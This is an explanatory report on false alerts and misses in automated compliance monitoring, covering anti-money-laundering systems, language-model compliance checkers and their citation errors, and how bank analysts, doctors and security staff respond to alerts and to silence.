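# Errors in AI compliance monitoring and how people respond to them

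## What a compliance monitor does and how it goes wrong

A compliance monitor is a computer system that checks transactions, messages or other records and raises an alert when one may break a rule. Banks use them to look for money laundering and payments to people under sanctions. Auditors use them to check ledgers, employers to check staff messages, and hospitals to check prescriptions and access to patient files. Older systems apply rules that people wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning, and some now use large language models, which can read a policy and a case file and give a verdict in prose.

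In most of these settings a person decides what to do about each alert, so what the organisation catches depends on both the system and the reviewer. The system may flag innocent activity or miss a violation, and the reviewer may dismiss a correct alert or act on a false one.

Money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income, is the best-documented case because the law requires banks to watch for it and report suspected cases. The survey *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites an estimate by United Nations officials that laundering amounts to 2.1% to 4% of the world economy.

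### From data feed to report

For example, a nurse might normally use her US bank account to receive her salary and pay rent and bills. One Monday, $62,000 arrives by transfer, and on Wednesday she sends $40,000 of it to another bank.

The bank's core system copies the record of each payment to the monitor, with its amount, time, country, channel and both accounts. The monitor cannot raise an alert about a payment missing from that feed. It then tests each record it receives. A rule might check whether an incoming transfer exceeds ten times the account's usual monthly income, while a statistical model might use the transfer and the account's recent history to calculate a score between 0 and 1. Either way, the system opens an alert if the result crosses a threshold that someone at the bank or its software supplier chose.

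The alert comes with a file. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026; AML stands for anti-money-laundering) lists the usual contents: the rule or score that triggered the alert, the threshold and time window, the surrounding transactions, what the bank knows about the customer, and any earlier alerts and cases. The alert joins a queue, and a first reviewer, called a level-1 analyst, looks for an ordinary explanation. The nurse may well have one. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual that US bank examiners share, names a property sale, an inheritance and a gift as legitimate events that can trigger an automated monitor. (The manual comes from the FFIEC, the joint council of US bank regulators, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law on money laundering.) If the file shows that the nurse has just sold a flat, the analyst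 closes the alert.

If it shows nothing of the kind, the alert goes to an investigator, who has more time and better tools, including months of account history, related accounts and press searches. The investigator writes a conclusion and a recommendation, and a designated person or a committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it may involve laundering, that it is meant to evade the reporting rules, or that it has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. They have 30 days to file, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The deadline runs from the date a review concludes that the activity is suspicious, which can be well after the alert.

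Some banks put another model between the monitor and the analysts. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes a "triage model" that scores the alerts the rules have raised and either reorders the queue or removes the low scorers. No person sees a removed alert, so it has the same practical effect as no alert. A violation can still come to light when the monitor has raised nothing, because bank staff can refer something odd that they notice at the counter, and the police can ask about a customer.

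### Rules, classifiers and language models

A fixed rule flags activity that meets a written condition. FFIEC's examples include cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, just under the level above which American banks must report cash to the government, and a series of $3,000 transactions that adds up to $30,000 within 15 days. Supervisors like such rules because it is easy to see why they flagged something, but people who learn the thresholds can stay under them.

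A trained classifier learns from past cases instead of applying a written condition. Engineers give it cases labelled, say, "reported" and "not reported", and it finds the combination of features that best separates the two. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, did this for Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, using 66 facts available as soon as a customer files a claim. Their best model placed nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases among the 2 to 6% of claims it ranked as most suspicious. Related systems need no labels and look for departures from the customer's own past or from the behavior of similar customers. They can miss suspicious behavior that was already part of the customer's past. FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing business that deposits large sums of cash, when such a business would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. The deposits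 look normal compared with the business's own history.

Language models can check documents for compliance. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste. One pass of a model (Claude Opus 4.8) turned a 50-page lending policy into 36 checkable rules, and a second pass tested each loan application against each rule. For every rule, the model gave a justification and a verdict of compliant, not compliant, "missing information" or "manual review required". On 11 real applications with 13 known exceptions to policy, the system flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions and found others that the bank's own reviewers had overlooked. It also tended to flag too much, though the extent is unknown because Voboril and a bank expert checked only selected findings.

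The type of system affects which errors to expect. On synthetic alerts, Torres and colleagues found that a threshold rule caught 78% of the cases that deserved escalation, but only 18% of its escalations were warranted. A language model working from the alert summary alone caught fewer of the deserving cases (60%), but a larger share of its escalations were warranted (31%). A conventional classifier beat that model on both measures. The best results came from a language model that could consult policy documents and similar past cases.

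### Four outcomes and a worked example

Each item a monitor checks has one of four outcomes. A true alert flags a real violation, and a false alert, or false positive, flags something innocent. A miss, or false negative, is a violation that raises no alert, and a correct silence is an innocent item that raises none.

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, and 1,000 of them are violations. The base rate, the share of items that are violations, is 0.1%. The monitor flags 800 of the violations and 1.5% of the 999,000 innocent transactions.

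| | Violations | Innocent transactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 true alerts | 14,985 false alerts | 15,785 |
| No alert | 200 misses | 984,015 correct silences | 984,215 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system looks respectable from either column. It finds four violations in five and leaves 98.5% of innocent transactions alone. An analyst working through the queue, however, sees only the top row, where 800 alerts out of 15,785 are right. That share is the precision, and here it is about 5%. In general, with base rate *b*, a share *d* of violations flagged and a share *f* of innocent items flagged,

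precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The monitor flags a small share of innocent transactions, but there are 999 innocent transactions for every violation.

These invented numbers are close to commonly cited ones. Mehta, Musgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics*, put the illicit share of transactions at "often well below 0.1%" and repeat an industry estimate that more than 95% of rule-based alerts are false. Many papers repeat this estimate, which researchers mostly take from one another or from the industry without counting alerts at a bank.

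People also often misread "95% false positives". It means that 95 of every 100 alerts are wrong, not that the bank suspects 95% of its customers or that the system flags 95% of innocent activity. The share of innocent activity that gets flagged is called the false positive rate, and in the example it is 1.5%. Mehta and colleagues write in one place of alerts that are 95% false positives and in another of "false positive rates" above 95%, which taken literally would describe a monitor that flags nearly everything. Hong, Lim and Kim (2026), in *DOiT*, avoid this confusion by using "alert false-positive share" for one minus precision. The two figures are far apart in their test data, where a screening step selected 6,057 of 141,389 accounts in a synthetic bank network, and 448 of those selected were involved in laundering. So 93% of the selected accounts were innocent, but the step selected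 only 4% of all innocent accounts.

The number of customers affected may be smaller than the number of false alerts, because one customer can trigger several. A café that banks its takings every Friday may set off the same rule each time, so 14,985 false alerts could fall on 14,000 customers or on 2,000, and it is impossible to tell which from the transaction figures alone.

The base rate also makes laboratory results hard to apply to a bank. Mehta and colleagues tested one of their models on 200 simulated trading accounts, a fifth of which were suspicious. About half of its alerts were correct at a false positive rate of 15%, which implies that it found about 60% of the suspicious accounts. With the same detection and false positive rates in a population where one account in a thousand is suspicious, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

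### What the threshold does

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent activity. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) tested one classifier at several settings on about 1.43 million synthetic transactions, of which about 1,697 were laundering. They compared it with simple rules based on large amounts and cross-border payments. The counts below for the two middle settings are calculated from their reported percentages.

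| Monitor and setting | Alerts | Violations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, very strict threshold | 72 | 64 (3.8%) | 89% |
| Classifier, top 1% of scores | 14,257 | about 236 (13.9%) | 1.7% |
| Classifier, top 5% of scores | 71,284 | about 580 (34.2%) | 0.8% |
| Simple rules | 152,464 | 525 (30.9%) | 0.3% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this classifier as 89% precise, even though it would miss 96% of the laundering at that setting. At its loosest setting, it is a better detector than the rules, finding slightly more laundering with fewer than half the alerts, but it still misses about two-thirds. The data come from a simulator and the rules are crude, so the figures cannot predict any bank's results, but the trade-off between precision and the share of laundering caught would appear anywhere.

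How a bank should set its threshold depends on the consequences of each error, one of which is work for analysts. Nahimana and Gaba assume, for illustration, that each alert takes an analyst 20 minutes and that a shift has six productive hours. At that pace the 15,785 alerts of the running example take about 5,260 hours, or 877 shifts. FFIEC tells examiners that banks should not tailor alert volume "solely to meet existing staffing levels", though banks may be tempted to set the threshold so that their current analysts can clear the queue. Hong and colleagues instead treat staffing as fixing how many accounts a bank can review, which is probably the more accurate description of practice.

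A bank can use several cut-offs instead of one. Nahimana and Gaba propose four bands: no case for scores below 0.10, a light check up to 0.60, a full case up to 0.95, and a fast track to the reporting decision above that. Bands spread the reviewers' effort more sensibly, but someone still has to choose the cut-offs, and no one reviews anything in the bottom band.

### Errors by cause

Fixing a monitor's errors requires knowing what caused them, not just how many there are, because two false alerts with different causes may need entirely different repairs.

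| Error | Cause | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| False alert | Broad rule | A limit on cash deposits takes in every busy restaurant |
| False alert | Mistaken identity | A customer shares a name with someone on a sanctions list |
| False alert | Bad data | A duplicate record or an outdated occupation makes normal activity look odd |
| False alert | Harmless activity that fits the rule | An inheritance produces a sudden large credit |
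| Miss | Data never fed in | A new payment product does not reach the monitor |
| Miss | Configuration fault | A rule reads the wrong field or skips some accounts |
| Miss | High threshold | The score or amount falls just short |
| Miss | Unfamiliar pattern | A new method resembles nothing in the rules or the training data |
| Borderline alert | Thin evidence | The record shows the payments but not their purpose |
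| Borderline alert | Vague rule | A word such as "suspicious" has several fair readings |
| Borderline alert | Unsure model | The score sits near the cut-off, or the model asks for manual review |
| Language-model error | Invented reason | The flag is right, but the policy it cites does not exist |
| Language-model error | Wrong rule | The flag is right, but the act broke a different rule |
| Language-model error | Verdict detached from the rule | The model reacts to the scenario and would flag it under any rule |

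Mistaken identity is the main error in sanctions screening, where the monitor compares customers' names with official lists. The usual method, *fuzzy matching*, scores how similar two spellings are. Tolerant settings flag many innocent people with similar names, while strict ones miss listed people whose names have several spellings. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) reports a test of both problems on 12,200 invented customers built from the British and European Union lists. Fuzzy matching found only 69% of listed people when their Arabic-origin names appeared in Turkish spelling. Adding a second technique, which compares numerical representations of the names, raised this to 74%. The rest never produced an alert, so no human or machine reviewer could have caught them. When three open language models acted as first reviewers of the alerts, they passed on between 0.6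 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 screened, compared with 24.4 for a simple date-of-birth rule. The study still recommends using such models only after a fixed date check, and sending every case with a doubt about the name to a person.

A better matcher can sometimes reduce both false positives and missed matches, whereas moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) found that language models cut false positives by 92% on average and raised detection by 11% relative to the best fuzzy-matching method.

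Misses are harder to study because they leave no file. The configuration faults at the cryptocurrency firm Coinbase Europe are a rare public case. FFIEC describes a more ordinary example, in which a bank finds that its filter for *structuring*, the splitting of cash into amounts that avoid a report, fires only on daily totals above $10,000. The filter works as written but misses the most common form of structuring, which keeps each transaction slightly below that figure. Classifiers also miss small transactions. In the Rwandan study, 1,034 of the classifier's 1,633 misses at the strict threshold were transactions of between 1,000 and 10,000 currency units, amounts that blend in with ordinary shop payments and remittances. Launderers also change their methods in response to monitoring, as Mehta and colleagues point out, so a model trained on past cases becomes less effective at detecting new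 ones.

Better detection may not settle borderline alerts. Whether a deposit counts as structuring, for example, depends on the depositor's purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 to avoid a report has broken the law, but the payment record is identical to that of a shopkeeper who lawfully deposits $9,500 because that was the week's takings. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, stated in guidance with the banking regulators that a transaction near the $10,000 line does not by itself require such a report. The bank needs some ground to suspect evasion, and the monitor usually cannot supply it. In Voboril's loan test, 25 of 396 checks came back as missing information, mostly because the policy pointed to documents that the system could not open. Two more came back as needing manual review, one of which involved a rule with unclear requirements on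 capital and cash flow.

### Errors particular to language models

When a fixed rule flags a violation, the rule itself is the reason. A language model generates both its verdict and its explanation as text, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

Torres and colleagues measured this on synthetic laundering alerts. When the model saw only the alert summary and the transactions, 62% of its citations pointed to evidence that existed. The rate of invented policy was 14%, and that of wrong amounts, dates or thresholds was 11%. Giving the model a set of documents to cite from raised valid citations to 96% and cut invented policy to 5%. Adding automatic checks on whether the conclusion changed when key facts changed brought these figures to 98% and 2%. Much of the trouble therefore came from asking for references without supplying any. The remaining errors still matter in a bank, because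 a reviewer may copy an invented policy into a report without looking it up. Reviewers who do look for it and can't find it have good reason to distrust an alert that may be sound.

Naming the wrong rule is a milder version of the same fault. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations in 318 simulated customer-service conversations and tested whether language models could identify, turn by turn, which guideline applied and whether the agent had broken it. GPT-5, since superseded, flagged between 78 and 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, but a flag counted even if the model named the wrong guideline. GPT-5 got both the guideline and the verdict right on every turn in only 28 to 47% of conversations. This figure is lower partly because the average conversation has almost 17 turns and one mistake fails the whole conversation. It would still matter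 to a compliance officer who must tell an employee which rule they broke.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors that check a language model's output against written rules in areas such as data protection and finance. In one example, a firm has kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90, and the detector correctly flags it. The detector flags the case just as readily when the researchers substitute an unrelated rule or delete the rule altogether, which they call *rule blindness*. This is unsurprising for several of the detectors, because they never receive the rule. But one detector did receive it and cited the position of the right clause 91 to 95% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when that clause was replaced with one that permitted the conduct.

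This could seriously mislead an organisation that amends its policy, because the detector would go on flagging what the old policy forbade, with correct-looking references to the new one. Ordinary accuracy tests would not expose the fault, because on four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a crude word-counting program that never saw the rule scored about as well as the detectors' own method or better. Sadhu and colleagues identify step-by-step reasoning as the remedy, since it avoided rule blindness in their tests and the fast detectors did not. Nobody has yet swapped the rules on the bank prototypes above to test whether this holds for them.

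### Responding to alerts and to silence

A reviewer can do four things with an alert:

- ignore it, which includes leaving it in a backlog that nobody reaches;
- dismiss it, closing it as harmless against the system's verdict;
- accept it, treating it as right and acting on it, for instance by filing a report or blocking a payment;
- escalate it to someone with more authority, time or knowledge.

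Some workflows, such as the scheme that Torres and colleagues use, add the option to keep watching the account, which postpones the choice. Whether a response is right depends on the alert. Dismissing an alert is correct if it is false, but if it is true, the result is a *wrongly dismissed alert*. This differs from a miss because the system found the violation and a person let it go. A long run of false alerts may weaken people's responses to the next alert (the cry-wolf effect), and people may also follow a system's output over better evidence of their own (automation bias). Dismissals can leave less documentation than reports. FinCEN confirmed in its 2025 guidance that American institutions have no duty to document a decision not to file a report.

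A bank also has to decide how to respond when the monitor raises no alert. It can take this as a sign that all is well, or it can check anyway through sampling, staff referrals or periodic account reviews.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer separated these two kinds of response. Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students run a simulated production task with a warning light that was informative for some and worthless for others. They only partly adjusted to the light's quality and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, and Meyer later developed this distinction in general terms in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. He called the response to an alert "compliance" and the response to silence "reliance". Compliance in this field means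 obeying the rules, so this report uses the word only in that sense from here on, but *reliance on silence* keeps Meyer's meaning. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both concepts have the advantage of describing what people observably do while leaving open whether the reason is trust, laziness or a heavy workload.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe people's responses to alerts and to silence as somewhat independent, each with its own influences. This is plausibly because reviewers learn how far to trust alerts from every false one in their queue, but learn how far to trust silence only from misses that somebody happens to discover.

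Their paper also uses signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise, to show how much weight a reviewer should give to an alert or its absence. A reviewer should act when the evidence is more likely under a violation than under innocence by at least a certain ratio. That ratio is the odds of innocence, multiplied by the harm of acting against an innocent party and divided by the harm of letting a violation pass. If the two harms are equal, the required ratio is simply the odds of innocence. In the running example, those odds are 999 to 1 before the monitor checks a transaction, so the reviewer's own evidence must be at least 999 times as likely under a violation as under innocence. After an alert, the odds are 14,985 to 800, and the required ratio falls to about 19. If there is no alert, the odds are 984,015 to 200, and it rises to about 4,920.

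Missing a violation and acting on a false alert seldom do equal harm. If missing a violation does more than 19 times as much harm, the alert alone justifies action, even though it is probably false. That may be reasonable when the action is a second look that the customer never notices, but it is much less so when the action is freezing an account. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer has separate evidence. An analyst who rereads the transactions the model has already scored, and finds them suspicious, has partly counted the same evidence twice.

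In a laboratory version, 60 students judged whether items from a simulated factory were defective, with help from a system that showed its verdicts in red or green. The students shifted their standards in the right direction but usually too little. Those who could barely tell the items apart themselves and had an accurate system fell furthest short, making about half the adjustment that the theory prescribes.

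### What "true" means

The running example begins with 1,000 violations. No bank knows how many violations it has, and "true" in a bank's statistics nearly always means something weaker than it does in the table.

In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, a true positive is an alert that an investigator judged suspicious, and that judgement triggers the report. FFIEC states that banks are not obliged to investigate or confirm the underlying crime, which is law enforcement's job, and calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague, in line with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards in this area. The same survey notes that banks generally receive little feedback on their reports.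 An investigator can therefore work for years without learning which of their suspicions were correct. Goldar and colleagues cite a study in which experienced anti-money-laundering professionals matched court outcomes no better than novices did.

Those judgements then become the labels used to train the next classifier. In the Norwegian insurance data, for example, Fremtind settled 99.9% of claims without investigation, and all of these count as legitimate. So do claims that investigators examined for fraud and cleared. The laundering class consists of 148 claims that the insurer both rejected and reported to the authorities. This labelling is reasonable, because court-confirmed cases are too rare to train on. But the resulting model predicts what Fremtind's investigators would report, so it is likely to miss what they overlook. Filing habits also affect the labels. Goldar and colleagues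 cite a British review which found that institutions without clear feedback tend to file reports defensively, mainly to show that they are complying.

Labels can be wrong in both directions. *AMLgentex* (2025), a simulator for laundering research, deliberately adds such mistakes to its data: innocent accounts labelled as laundering, guilty accounts that the monitor missed or an investigator wrongly cleared, and neighbours of a laundering account that pick up its label by association. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), another study on simulated payments, only 14.5% of criminal payments ever receive a confirmed label, and the more evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard ones. An alert on a criminal payment without a confirmed label counts as false. If the same share applied to the 800 true alerts in the running example, the bank would count only 116 of them as correct, and its measured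 precision would be 0.7% instead of 5%.

Simulated data avoid the problem of unknown truth, since whoever wrote the simulator decided which payments were criminal. They bring a different weakness, which *KONTOGRAPH* acknowledges: when one author writes both the crimes and the detector, the crimes may be easier to find than real ones. Labels made for written policies are not safe either. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on business tasks, includes a check of whether its compliance labels follow from the policy that the agents receive. Only 28 of 50 did. The labels rested on broader definitions than the policy contained, so an agent that applied the policy faithfully would lose marks for it. (A language model carried out the check, and some of the 22 failures may be its own mistakes.)

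A bank can calculate precision from its own files, even if the labels are imperfect, because precision concerns only flagged items. It can't calculate the share of violations it catches this way, because that requires counting the ones it missed. In the running example, those are 200 transactions among 984,215 that nobody had any reason to open.

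## Alerts that reviewers ignore or dismiss

At a precision of 5%, an analyst who works through twenty alerts finds about one violation. After a few weeks, the cry-wolf effect may set in, and the analyst may open alerts later, spend less time checking them, or close them out of habit with the same stock sentence. Some people respond to only a fraction of the alerts they receive. Managers may also raise a threshold or switch off a rule that annoys staff, so that reviewers no longer receive those alerts.

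Hospitals usually call this problem *alert fatigue*, a name that suggests the number of alerts wears people out. Many writers use the term for any high rate of dismissal. But a reviewer who isn't tired may dismiss most alerts because most are wrong. An organisation that mistakes this for fatigue may hire more staff when it needs a better rule for triggering alerts.

In laboratory studies, people often respond to about the same share of alarms as are genuine. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a task to work on while alarms went off that were genuine 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About nine in ten matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms, and the rest responded to almost all alarms or almost none. Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell the alarms apart. If a quarter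 of alarms are genuine, a person who responds to a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If missing a genuine alarm would be too harmful, it is better to respond to every one. Responding to only some alarms makes sense only if a person has evidence for choosing which, as a bank analyst usually does.

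### Sensible adjustment, lack of time and fatigue

A well-run bank should want some checks to be short. If each alert takes 20 minutes, as Nahimana and Gaba assume, the bank in the running example spends about 6.6 hours of work for each true alert. A rule that was right once in 1,000 alerts would cost 333 hours for each. A check is worth making when its cost is less than

precision × chance that the check recognises a violation × harm prevented.

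An analyst who checks the weaker rule's alerts quickly to save time for better ones is doing the job properly. Low precision alone does not justify ignoring alerts, because if the potential harm is large enough, even an alert with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth 20 minutes of review. But the analyst may not bear that harm. Analysts with a daily target lose the 20 minutes immediately and may never hear about money laundering they missed.

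Fatigue is a decline in attention even when the precision of the alerts stays the same. A fatigued analyst clears the fifteenth alert of the day with little scrutiny, but would have examined the same alert properly first thing in the morning. High volume can also shorten checks without tiring anyone. If the number of alerts doubles and staffing doesn't change, analysts have half as much time for each one.

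All three explanations predict many quick dismissals, so researchers cannot use the dismissal rate to choose between them. The explanations predict different results when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Reviewers adjusting to low precision | Reviewers short of time | Fatigued reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher precision, same volume | Checks lengthen once reviewers notice | Little change | Slow or partial recovery |
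| More alerts per person, same precision | Little change | Every check shortens | Later alerts in a shift suffer most |
| More time, same alerts | Little change | Checks lengthen | Improvement if the extra time includes rest |

A bank could also slip known violations into the queue and record whether analysts catch fewer of them late in a shift. A drop would suggest fatigue, because an alert's place in the queue is unrelated to whether it is right.

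The closest thing to such a test comes from American primary care. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed how 112 clinicians responded to drug warnings and to reminders about recommended care. Workload, measured by patients and visits, had no detectable effect on how often clinicians accepted alerts, but each additional reminder in a single visit cut the likelihood of acceptance by 30%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Responses to a newly introduced reminder did not decline over time, although they should have if exposure gradually makes people less responsive.

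These results count against the idea that clinicians ignore reminders because they are generally exhausted. A repeated reminder adds little new information, so it may be reasonable not to act on it again, and when several reminders appear in one short visit, the clinician has less time for each. But the study was observational, and visits that trigger many reminders differ from other visits in ways the records may not capture.

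Reviewers who adjust to low precision can also go wrong, because they rarely learn the true precision. An analyst who dismisses a true alert usually hears nothing more about it and will remember it as another false one. The bank also records it as false. If the analysts in the running example wrongly dismissed half of the 800 true alerts, the bank would record only 400 of the 15,785 alerts as correct, and the recorded precision would fall from 5.1% to 2.5%. Anyone who then adjusted to the recorded figure would check even less carefully, and the figure would probably fall further the next year.

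### Experiments on false alarms and misses

An automated aid can err by raising false alarms or by missing real problems, and psychologists have studied which error harms people's use of it more. Meyer's distinction between responding to alerts and relying on silence suggests that false alarms damage the first and misses damage the second. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested this prediction. Thirty-two undergraduates performed a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults, with an automated aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses.

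As predicted, misses affected only how much the students relied on the aid's silence. False alarms affected how they responded to both alerts and silence, and hurt overall performance more. People who learn that an aid gives false alarms seem to trust it less in general, including when it is silent.

False alarms seem to do more damage than misses even when both are equally easy to notice. Normally, a false alarm interrupts people, while a miss produces no alert. Rice and McCarley (2011) removed that difference in *Effects of Response Bias and Judgment Framing on Operator Use of an Automated Aid in a Target Detection Task*. Their participants searched simulated X-ray images of baggage with help from an automated aid. On every trial, one text message gave the aid's judgment, whether or not it had found something, and a second gave feedback, so a miss was as visible as a false alarm. False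 alarms still did more damage, both to performance and to people's use of the aid. The gap narrowed but did not close in a second experiment, when the researchers reworded the aid's false alarms as neutral messages. The wording of a warning therefore seems to contribute to the harm a false alarm does.

Both experiments measured how well a person and an aid performed together, on tasks that lasted about an hour and contained far more real targets than a bank's transactions do. They do not show that a bank should prefer misses to false alerts, since a missed violation causes harm regardless of its effect on trust. They probably also understate how much more false alerts damage trust than misses do in practice, because the baggage screeners received feedback on every miss and bank analysts almost never do.

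The closest evidence from compliance work concerns auditors, who use data-analysis tools to pick out entries that may signal a misstatement in a company's accounts. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) report an experiment in which practising auditors showed less scepticism in response to red flags from such a tool when its false positive rate was higher. They seem to use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that prove wrong, since they say further investigation is less likely to find a misstatement when the rate is high.

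They also tested whether consistent rewards for scepticism would help. The rewards significantly raised the auditors' scepticism, but not when the false positive rate was higher. This looks more like adjustment to the false positive rate than fatigue. An experiment is too short to wear people down as months of false alerts might, and the auditors held back when following up was least likely to uncover a misstatement. Whether they held back by the right amount depends on how much harm a missed misstatement does, and an auditor who expects to find nothing may give up sooner than investors would like.

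### Medication alerts

Doctors' responses to drug warnings are much better documented than bank analysts' responses to alerts. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software typically checks it against rules about allergies, doses, kidney function and other drugs. If the prescription conflicts with a rule, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or go ahead. The software logs the choice, and a pharmacist can later read the patient's chart and judge whether the choice was sound, but a bank can seldom review an analyst's decision in this way.

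In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts in the systems doctors use to enter orders. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. In the studies that assessed the overrides, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides to be appropriate.

An override rate cannot show that doctors ignore warnings, though people often quote the first pair of figures as proof that they do. In the running example, 95% of the alerts in the queue are false. A perfect reviewer, who dismissed all the false alerts and no others, would have the same 95% override rate as a reviewer who dismissed 95% of the queue at random. The perfect reviewer would keep all 800 true alerts, while the random one would keep about 40.

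Doctors also sometimes follow an alert's advice when they override it. "Will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended" were among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding a warning about two interacting drugs. If a doctor prescribes both drugs and orders the recommended blood test, the software records an override even though the alert served its purpose. But a doctor in a hurry can also pick "will monitor" from a menu and then not follow through.

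One of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011 and shows that the override rate is not very informative on its own. The last column below, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of all alerts that doctors overrode inappropriately.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts inappropriately overridden |
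|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Drug not on the approved list | 85.0% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Two interacting drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy warnings and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings and nearly always wrong to override the kidney warnings. The allergy overrides were perhaps right because many allergy records are out of date or the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two as the same problem and might switch off both kinds of warning.

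The people judging overrides within each study agreed closely on which were appropriate, but the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Two intensive care studies, carried out partly in the same months of 2016, found override rates of about 87% and 92% for these warnings, yet one judged none of the overrides appropriate and the other 82%. Differences in doctors' skill can hardly explain that gap. The two hospitals may have shown different warnings, or the researchers may have used different standards, since each team drew up its own criteria.

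Inappropriate overrides seem to hurt patients. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked at adverse drug events, and all five reported an increase linked to inappropriate overrides.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied which alerts doctors override, using 18 months of records from the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The department's 611 doctors entered 748,339 medication orders, which produced 102,887 alerts, and they overrode 63.8% of these. The researchers call this rate relatively low. The hospital had designed its software to interrupt as little as possible, so a warning appeared as a line of text next to the order while the doctor was still typing.

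Yoo and colleagues counted an override whenever a doctor completed the order without making the relevant change, so the log doesn't show whether the doctor never noticed the line of text or read it and disagreed. The study also did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

It did find a pattern in the overrides. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. They overrode about half of the allergy alerts and 65.3% of the dose alerts. They overrode 86.4% of alerts for patients who came in with a cut and 49.4% for those with nausea and vomiting. Doctors who closed every warning by reflex would not produce these differences. They seem to have been more attentive when more was at stake, as we would expect from adjustment, although a tired doctor might also save what attention is left for the sickest patients.

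Senior doctors overrode a smaller share of their alerts than junior doctors did. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64.2%, fellows 61.1% and senior faculty 55.9%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's severity and complaint and for the type of alert and drug. This surprised them, since experienced doctors might expect to know better than the software. Residents also received nine-tenths of all the alerts, about 260 each over the 18 months, compared with 17 for each faculty member. The doctors who saw the most alerts therefore overrode the largest share, which fatigue could explain. The same pattern could also appear if residents were entering orders that a senior colleague had already decided on, and the records don't show whether this happened.

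### Security analysts and alerts that are technically right

Companies also employ analysts to watch for break-ins to their computer networks, and these analysts' alert queues resemble a bank's. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that receive these alerts, and interviewed 21. The survey respondents confirmed that their tools raise many false alerts and that someone has to check them by hand.

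In the interviews, many of the alerts that practitioners counted as false had correctly detected what the rule described. For example, an employee had logged in at three in the morning, but was on a business trip. Alahmadi and colleagues call such alerts *benign triggers*, and analysts may choose to ignore them because they know the ordinary explanation. In a bank, an alert about the nurse who has just sold a flat would be a benign trigger. The alert is still false in the sense that matters here, since nobody has broken a rule. To avoid it, the monitor would need information about the sale, because a more accurate detector would still raise the alert.

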